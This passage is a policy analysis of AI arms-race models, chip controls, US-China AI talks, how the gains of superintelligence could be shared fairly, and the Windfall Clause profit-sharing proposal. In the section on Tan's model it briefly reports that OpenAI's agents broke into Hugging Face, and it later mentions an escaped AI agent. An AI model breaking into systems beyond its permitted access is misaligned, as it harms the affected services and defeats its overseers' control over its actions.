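A simplified calculation shows when the state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best technology now, the attempt ends the race with probability *q*, through either a win or a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is *d*. If the attempt fails, the state loses as it would have anyway. Deploying therefore spares it the loss *e* with probability *q*, but brings a disaster with probability *d*. It gambles if

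*eq* > *d*.

Here are three laggards whose best technology carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster.

| Laggard | *e* | *q* | *eq* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and capable | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | Deploys |
| Less hostile, equally capable | 0.2 | 40% | 0.08 | Waits |
| Hostile but weak | 0.5 | 15% | 0.075 | Waits |

If the hostile and capable laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better, perhaps at a risk of 1 per cent instead of 10. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which a capable state is frustrated at being behind. If the laggard is weak or not very hostile, a close race is more dangerous, because the laggard does nothing dangerous until it catches up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the worst case was a dead heat that the competitors knew about. In the model discussed here, two level states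 each have a fair chance of mastering the technology first.

Evenly matched states still take some risks. In this example, both wait for full mastery only if enmity is 0.05 or less. A reckless laggard can also make the leader hurry, because winning sooner ends the danger that the laggard will cause a disaster.

The other main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the better-understood version carries a 5 per cent risk each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent risk, neither state uses it, and both wait until they are level and then deploy only the safer version. By the model's formulas, a race that starts with one state ahead then ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time. If researchers cut the 22 per cent risk to 16, both states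 deploy their most powerful version immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 17 per cent. Even cutting the most powerful version's risk almost to 5 per cent would leave the overall risk slightly higher than it was at 22 per cent.

In Gan's model, racing developers also responded to better safety research by speeding up, but most of the safety gain remained. The result is worse in Stafford and colleagues' model because a state chooses between a few distinct versions of a technology, so a small safety improvement can lead it to use a much more dangerous one. When enmity is higher, states are already willing to use their most powerful technology at greater risk, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists might sometimes hold back a small improvement in a weapon's safety until they have a large one.

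They also consider whether other countries should help a dangerous laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could work in the model, but they advise against relying on either. Reducing enmity is a better aim because it never increases the risk. All these results describe the safest equilibrium available, which real governments may not reach.

### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

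Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in some races the size of a possible catastrophe makes no difference to whether the two sides stop.

In his model, either of two states can deploy AGI at a cost of *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and gives the state that deployed it a prize worth *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*, whichever of them was responsible. If the winner takes the whole prize, the state that moves first expects

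π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

A state decides whether to go first by subtracting the second amount from the first. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves π*V* − *I*. Going first is therefore better than going second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the AGI is safe half the time and each state loses 400 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects −160 and the other expects −200, so each would rather go first even though both expect a large loss. A state with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 420. Tan calls the range between 20 and 420 the "suicide region", because competing states deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If each state would lose 4,000 in a catastrophe instead, the bottom of the range stays at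 20 and the top rises to 4,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which only competition makes it rational to deploy.

But the calculation compares going first with going second, so it assumes that somebody is about to deploy. If neither state does, both get 0, which is much better than −160. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and a larger *D* would give it a stronger reason to. Tan explains that nuclear deterrence differs because a state that doesn't launch first can expect to survive, provided its threat to retaliate is credible, so the cost of nuclear war stays in its calculation.

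Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can hold back together once they would lose more from a catastrophe than they'd gain by being first. He replies that his own model is about a race already under way, in which a state assumes its rival will accelerate. That fairly describes how some officials think, but his model can't show whether an agreement is possible, because it assumes the rival won't stop.

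The cancellation also assumes that a catastrophe hurts both states equally and that the AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. Its advantage from going first rises from 40 to 90, and 40 of the 90 comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The size of the catastrophe now matters, and a larger one gives the state more reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their own companies. Two rivals can each believe that their own AGI would be safer, although at most one of them can be right.

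Tan thinks inspections would help early in such a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take more care. They could do harm near the end, because a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster wouldn't stop the race, since the prize would be as large as before. The events of 2026 partly support him. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, company leaders called for a slowdown and the two governments began discussing warnings about AI incidents, but neither government agreed to limit the pace.

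### Race, threaten or hold back

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake if an authoritarian state got it first. He also argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment, much as the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

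Current American policy favours speed. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that President Trump began by cancelling rules requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and that his AI plan is called "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

A government that believes this will probably not use its lead for safety work, and Aschenbrenner's plan fails unless it does. The plan also requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and then to accept American terms. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Supporters of racing still have one good answer, that if China will race whatever the United States does, holding back avoids few of these dangers and gives up the lead.

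In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states should threaten to disable any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expects others to respond like this, none has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence, and states would not need to trust their rivals to deter them.

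The plan is attractive because it relies only on self-interest and might delay superintelligence long enough for safety research to advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it seriously but doubt it would stay stable. Better security could defeat sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving only missiles, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. Over time, more efficient methods would let developers do without huge data centres, leaving fewer targets to threaten. However, a race could also lead to war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which risk is greater.

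Like Katzke and Futerman, they themselves think states shouldn't race at all. They represent the disagreement with numbers that show only the order of a state's preferences.

| | If racing pays | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

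They assign a lower value to a mutual race because of dangers such as war, misuse and losing control of the AI, and a lower value to racing alone because the winner may not dominate anyone. A lead might have to be very large to be decisive, and rivals can narrow even a large one by stealing the model. Most AI companies couldn't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

Even with these changes, a state never does worse by racing if its rival's choice is fixed. Racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but against a rival that races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for holding back depends on the rival's choice not being fixed. They argue that a state that races convinces its rival to do the same, while one that holds back can still influence its rival through threats, inspections, sanctions or a share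 of the technology. They also note that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If the risk of extinction were high enough, even being left behind would be better than a mutual race, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. They also admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement, which would need penalties strong enough to outweigh the hope of dominating the world. Still, the Cold War shows that bitter enemies can cooperate on safety when it suits them both. The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches, because it too wanted to prevent Soviet weapons from going off by accident.

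### Whether there is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson think it is a mistake to treat AI development as a race that a country can win. The race to the Moon had a finish line, but a country that builds a better AI system is ahead only until its rival catches up. To win for good, it would have to conquer or permanently disable the other country. They also argue that faster progress by one country helps its rivals advance. OpenAI revealed little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also train their models on answers from rivals' models, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

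Leads do sometimes last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, where a few countries or companies have stayed ahead for decades. A lead in AI could also last if AI becomes good enough at improving itself. They expect diminishing returns to prevent this, but they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. In any case, competition is a race in the sense used so far if being first brings a large advantage, even if no one wins for good.

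There is little evidence that China's government is racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, as saying that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors run technology companies that want lighter regulation. But a government that was racing would have good reason not to say so, so Beijing's public statements are weak evidence either way.

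Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk makes caution look like weakness and can persuade a rival that it needs to start racing. Arbel and Tokson make the same point about defensive spending, which looks aggressive to a rival and provokes more spending.

The fear of a German atomic bomb shows how hard it can be to leave a race once the reason for it has gone. By 1942 Germany had given up trying to build a bomb in time for the war. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little its scientists had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead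 in missiles also led to a buildup. But governments can also underestimate a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years before American intelligence had thought most likely.

### Talks and chip controls in late 2026

China is close behind the United States. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which may matter more to armies. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer.

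On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump was meanwhile resisting calls for a slowdown because it would help China catch up. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

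Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on AI in November and better crisis communication between their armed forces. According to the Chinese account of the talks, which Stan describes in *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said that the countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

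Within a week of the summit's end, Trump seemed to change course. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the change on 2 October, just after he had announced the voluntary accord with American companies. But the talks survived, and on 10 November Bessent said that Trump himself had ordered a dialogue on superintelligence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them.

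*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described the dialogue as already launched. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still due in November, and it isn't clear whether they took place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a crisis, a working channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

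The United States has tightened its controls on chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips since 19 November. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips overseas. On 3 December Congress was considering stricter controls as part of its annual defence bill.

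A longer lead would give the United States more time to spend on safety, as both Aschenbrenner and Amodei want. But if the controls make China more hostile and leave it further behind yet still capable, they could put it in the position where a state is most likely to gamble, according to Stafford and colleagues' model.

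## What a fair division of the gains would be

If two rival developers promise to share the gains from advanced AI, each has less reason to hurry, but everyone else may still get nothing. Whether that would be fair depends on who else has a claim and what they have a claim to.

Profits are the easiest gains to divide, and they go first to the developers' shareholders. The gains that reach people as cheaper goods and new medicines can be much larger. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Access to the AI systems matters too, because people can use them to learn and to make money. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US central bank, describes an experiment in which AI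 cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 per cent, with the largest improvements among those who had done worst without it.

People may also want a say in what the systems do. Control is harder to share than access, because one person can gain more of it only if someone else loses some, while a developer can give another person access to a model without taking it from anyone.

### Who gains now

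American workers receive a record low share of their country's income. Their pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of that income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year is likely to be the first since records began in 1929 that workers get less than half. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) gives a different measure, by which labour's share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter. That share had stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century.

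AI can't explain most of that fall, which happened long before ChatGPT. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that labour's share of business income outside farming fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, but it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay, because profits can grow faster than wages. But if AI does replace many workers, it will do so in an economy where owners already take an unusually large share of income.

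Few people own much of that economy. According to Barr, the richest tenth of American households hold 59 per cent of the country's wealth and the poorest half hold less than 3 per cent. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Later share sales have probably reduced these stakes. Alphabet owns Google, and Elon Musk controls the company that now includes xAI. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet and, since November, in Anthropic, but people without savings can't buy many.

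AI use is also uneven. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones. In the United States, according to Barr, 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with only 10 per cent of those with a high school education or less. He thinks competition could make AI cheap and available to everyone, or a few dominant companies could keep most of the gains, but he doesn't predict which.

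### Who has a claim, and why

The people who built the systems and paid for them have the most familiar claim to the gains. They risked money and years of work, and fewer people would do that if others took the proceeds. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that if people acquire their property fairly and trade it freely, the result is just, however unequal.

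But in a close race, a developer that finishes a week early may win nearly everything despite contributing hardly more than its rival, and both built on public research. A developer that wins by cutting corners on safety has also improved its chances by endangering other people, which is hard to call fair acquisition. Nozick himself spent a chapter on risk and when people owe compensation for imposing it.

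Equal shares become more attractive if AI does nearly all the work, because effort then explains little about who is rich, and nobody earned the luck of living near a leading developer. An equal payment is also simple, since no official has to judge anyone's merit or need. However, a person with an expensive illness would still be worse off than a healthy neighbour with the same payment. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out another difficulty for people who value equality for its own sake. They have to say that making the rich poorer is in one way an improvement, even if it helps nobody.

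Parfit's alternative was to give priority to the worst off. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives two reasons for handing $100 to a poor person instead of a rich one. The money will probably do the poor person more good. Even if it doesn't, perhaps because the rich person has no cash and needs a taxi home, the poor person has a stronger claim to it because their life is going worse. But this standard ignores how people became badly off, so a worker who loses a good job to AI gets nothing as long as enough people elsewhere are poorer.

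That worker might instead demand payment for the loss. Writers, artists and programmers have a related claim, because developers trained their models on the work of millions of people, most of whom never agreed to it. But it is hard to work out how much to pay and to whom. Developers couldn't have built a large model without that work as a whole, but removing one person's writing would barely change the model, so a payment for what each person added would be close to zero. Job losses are also hard to trace, because a graduate whom a company never hired can't prove that AI was the reason. Barr sees little sign of job losses across the economy so far, but some evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations.

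A farmer who has no job that AI could take and has never put anything online gets nothing from such payments. But the argument from shared risk includes the farmer, as it does the girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues imagine. They extend the argument into a general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, because the victim of an ordinary accident can claim damages afterwards, but after a catastrophe that kills everyone nobody is left to pay.

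It isn't clear how large that compensation should be. Suppose a person would want $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. At the same rate, they would want $100,000 to accept a 1 per cent chance. Paying that to 8 billion people would take $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Poor people tend to accept danger for less money, so payments set this way would give them less than richer people for the same risk.

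Compensating people for a risk also doesn't replace getting their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. It would save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and if the driver jumped anyway, a refund wouldn't make it right. The fact that everyone shares the risk of advanced AI is a good reason for developers to share the gains if they go ahead, but it doesn't show that going ahead is permissible.

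### One windfall, three divisions

Suppose AI brings in $8 trillion a year in a world of 8 billion people, and 80 million shareholders own the developers in equal parts. The poorest 2 billion people, including our farmer, live on $1,000 a year each, and everyone else has at least $5,000. Because of AI, 100 million workers have lost jobs that paid $40,000 a year and now work in jobs that pay $15,000. The table shows what one person in each position would receive each year.

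| | Shareholder | Displaced worker | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for those who built and paid | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Priority to the worst off | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |

An equal share doubles the farmer's income but replaces 4% of the worker's lost pay. If the worst off have strict priority, the whole windfall goes to raising the incomes of the poorest 2 billion people to $5,000 each. The worker does badly in every row, which is the strongest argument for treating displacement as a separate claim. Replacing all the lost pay would cost $2.5 trillion, less than a third of the windfall, and the rest would still give everyone on Earth about $690.

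If everyone faces the same danger, the argument from shared risk leads to a division similar to the one in the middle row, though the payments could be smaller. But none of these divisions gives the farmer any say in how developers use AI.

### When a small share is enough

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's views, whatever they were before, rather than choosing between the usual standards of fairness. They give three reasons, besides shared risk, to care more than usual about how people divide the gains.

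Superintelligence could make wealth and power far more concentrated. Income from property is already distributed less equally than income from work, and AI that replaces workers would shift more income from work to property. Automated security and surveillance could also let a government stay in power without public support.

They also argue that people should want to share because nobody knows who will win. This is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for society without knowing their own place in it. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so most people would do well to exchange a small chance of vast wealth for a guaranteed share, much as they buy insurance. The argument also applies to power, since most people would rather have guaranteed control over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of controlling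 ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. But the argument is weaker now than it was in 2018, because shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to think they will be among the winners, so they have less to gain from this kind of insurance.

The remaining reason is that as the world gets richer, paying everyone a given amount takes a smaller share of its output. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would give everyone $40,000 a year. In 2017, the same share would have given each person only about $530. With the population of 2018, world output would have to grow to about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how output is measured, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks that human-level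 AI could cut the doubling time to a year or even a month.

The same thing happens in the example. If the windfall were 50 times as large, each shareholder would receive $5 million a year. If the shareholders gave up a twentieth of it, each would keep $4.75 million and every person on Earth would get $2,500. That is two and a half times what the farmer would get from an equal split of the original windfall.

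Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the most important thing is for the winners to share at least something. If a state were so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1 per cent instead of nothing would matter far more than giving 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. They think the winners could end up sharing if many groups with different values each keep some influence, or if a single dominant group is at least slightly generous. Relying on one group's generosity is much riskier, because people would have no remedy if it changed its mind.

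The argument doesn't apply to rank or power, and it depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. A comfortable income also doesn't meet every standard of fairness, since someone who believes in equal shares would still object to $2,500 for the farmer and $4.75 million for the shareholder.

### The people who can't wait

Some people will die before the gains arrive, so the timing of superintelligence also affects who benefits. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and he rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With medicine from a safe superintelligence, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone, and the only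 choice is to launch it now or never, launching it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. By Bostrom's simplest formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

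(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and launching at once would have given each of them about a four-in-five chance of being saved. The table applies the formula to several cases.

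| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk at launch | Wait if the risk is 20% now | Wait if the risk is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

These numbers don't justify the race in Gan's model, where a common rule cuts the risk from 75 to 6 per cent but delays superintelligence by a little over four years. About a tenth of people would die of other causes during the delay. Assuming a catastrophe kills everyone, a person alive today would have about an 85 per cent chance of reaching a safe superintelligence under the common rule, compared with 25 per cent in the race. But if racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, more people now living would die during the same delay than it could save.

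Delaying superintelligence would harm some people more than others. Old and sick people may not live through the delay, while poor people have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. One objection is that people over 70 have already had a full life, so the young, who have time to wait, should count for more. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

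In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because safety research should advance fastest once researchers have a real system to study. He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper's attitude abhorrent. He objects that it leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Including them would greatly strengthen the case for waiting, since a few years' delay would harm them very little. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, though he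 cites no survey. His main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence.

Bostrom warns in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper defends studying the interests of people now alive as one part of a larger moral view. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the point about consent. A dying patient could add that nobody asked her to agree to a delay. Whether her complaint is as strong as that of someone killed by an unsafe AI depends on whether failing to save people is as bad as killing them, which philosophers have long disputed.

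Bostrom's calculation also leaves out who would get the medicine. If only one person in ten received it, average life expectancy after a safe launch would still be 176 years, and launching would raise the average at any risk of death below 77 per cent. But the other nine would face the same risk and gain no extra years. Unless they benefited in some other way, they would have no reason to accept any risk, so the case for moving quickly depends on a believable promise to share.

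## Promises by companies to give away very large profits

A promise to share profits is more reliable if a court can enforce it, and a company gives up less by making the promise before anyone knows who will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed proposal based on these two points. The clause, an idea Bostrom suggested in 2014, is a voluntary but legally binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever become a noticeable share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues aren't very confident that companies should adopt it, but they think it deserves serious study. OpenAI helped pay for their work.

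### What a company would owe

The rates rise in steps, like those of an income tax. The table applies the report's illustrative schedule to its example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
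| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion on the next $2.41 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because the profit is too small |

The company owes $488 billion for the year, a little under 10 per cent of its profit. Divided among 8 billion people, that is $61 each. If it all went to the poorest 2 billion, each would get $244, which would raise the income of the farmer in the earlier example by about a quarter.

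Each higher rate applies only to the profit above its threshold, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The thresholds depend on world output because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary if AI made the economy many times larger. The 1 per cent band is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Starting with this band would let everyone practise with small sums, and a company that had been paying for years would find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound by the promise.

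Anthropic would owe nothing today, since it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. It would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit, because its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in late November and the threshold, 0.1 per cent of world output, is now more than $100 billion. In 2018, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above that threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco.

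### Why it is cheap to promise early

A promise to pay $488 billion a year costs a company little if it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and every year after that. They discount the payments by 10 per cent a year. If the windfall were certain, the payments would together be worth $64.9 billion in 2019. With a 1 per cent chance, the promise costs $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year.

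By the same method, a company that put its chance of very large profits at 20 per cent and expected to start paying in ten years would be giving up about $340 billion, more than a fifth of what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading. The cost of signing rises quickly as a company's prospects improve, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that time was short. The leading developers may already have passed the point at which signing is easy.

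A company's directors have to act in its interests, but American law lets them make gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Its courts generally defer to directors' judgement if a gift is reasonable, and they use the federal tax limit of 10 per cent of taxable income as a rough guide. Under the illustrative schedule, payments exceed 10 per cent once profits reach about 1.9 per cent of world output, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then, although he had made more than $5 billion from them by 2013.

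In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers, keep customers and avoid hostile laws, and these benefits would begin as soon as it signed. This argument is sound for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but directors who tell investors that they expect to win would find it harder to use. No court has ruled on such a clause.

### Who would hold and spend the money

The company would sign its contract with a separate body, which O'Keefe and colleagues call a distributor. The distributor would receive the money, spend it or pass it on, and sue if the company didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to do as much good as possible per dollar, answer for its decisions, be acceptable to the public and keep the companies' cooperation. These aims conflict. For instance, a company might be more willing to sign if it had some influence over the spending, but the public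 would then have less reason to trust the result.

They suggest that people could elect some of the distributor's managers, that international organisations could have a say, or that individuals could sue the distributor for mismanagement. By default they would spend the money worldwide, because the risks and job losses are worldwide too. But they don't choose between equal payments and help for the poorest, so the clause doesn't settle the dispute over standards of fairness. They acknowledge that it also leaves the company in control of the AI.

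### How a shared prize calms the race

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, under which the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A new quantity, *d*, measures how much a company dislikes the money going to the clause's causes, on the same scale as enmity. For a company, the gift is as good as keeping the money if *d* is 0, and as bad as a disaster if *d* is 1.

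A safe win is now worth 1 − τ*d* to the winner and 1 − τ*d* − (1 − τ)*e* to a loser. The difference between winning and losing has shrunk from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*. Measured against the new value of winning, enmity becomes

*e*′ = *e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

In the earlier race, everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and that enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If both companies have pledged half the prize to causes they like fairly well (*d* = 0.2), enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and its rival's from 0.2 to 0.47. Both gain because the prize is much less likely to be lost in a disaster.

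The pledge must be large to have much effect. Under the illustrative schedule, a company with a $5 trillion profit gives away about a tenth of it, which would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to only 0.44. A clause designed to help the poor at little cost to companies would therefore do little to slow a race. It would have no effect if companies thought giving the money away was as bad as a disaster, since *e*′ would then equal *e*.

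Companies have to want to join, and none wants to be the only one, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. If the companies sign before they know who is ahead and pledge the whole prize, enmity falls to zero, all of them choose complete safety, and each gets 1 − *d* whoever wins. They sign if this is more than they expect from an ordinary race. The table applies the model's formulas to several races in which capabilities become public after the signing.

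| Teams | *e* | μ | Risk of disaster without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Highest *d* at which teams sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Companies have less to lose by signing when the race is more dangerous. In the two middle rows, they would sign even if they'd rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the causes the clause funds (*d* is greater than *e*). An unshared prize is worth little to them when a disaster will probably destroy it. Bova and colleagues add that nobody should make a race more dangerous to get companies to sign.

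A company might regret signing once it knows it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this will be rare, but their equations support that conclusion only when the race is close. Suppose two companies have pledged everything, with *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5. Each gets 0.8 under the clause. A leader ahead by 0.2 would get 0.4 without the clause, so it stays, although it would prefer to reduce the pledge to about 65 per cent, just enough to keep the race completely safe. A leader ahead by more than 0.4 does better without the clause, and when μ is 2, that happens in 64 per cent of races. Such a leader would choose a safety level of at least 0.8 anyway, so its departure would mainly hurt the intended recipients of the money. Legal enforcement of the promise therefore matters most when one company is clearly ahead.

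The model also requires every serious competitor to sign, including those in China, and a prize they can divide, unlike rank or military superiority.

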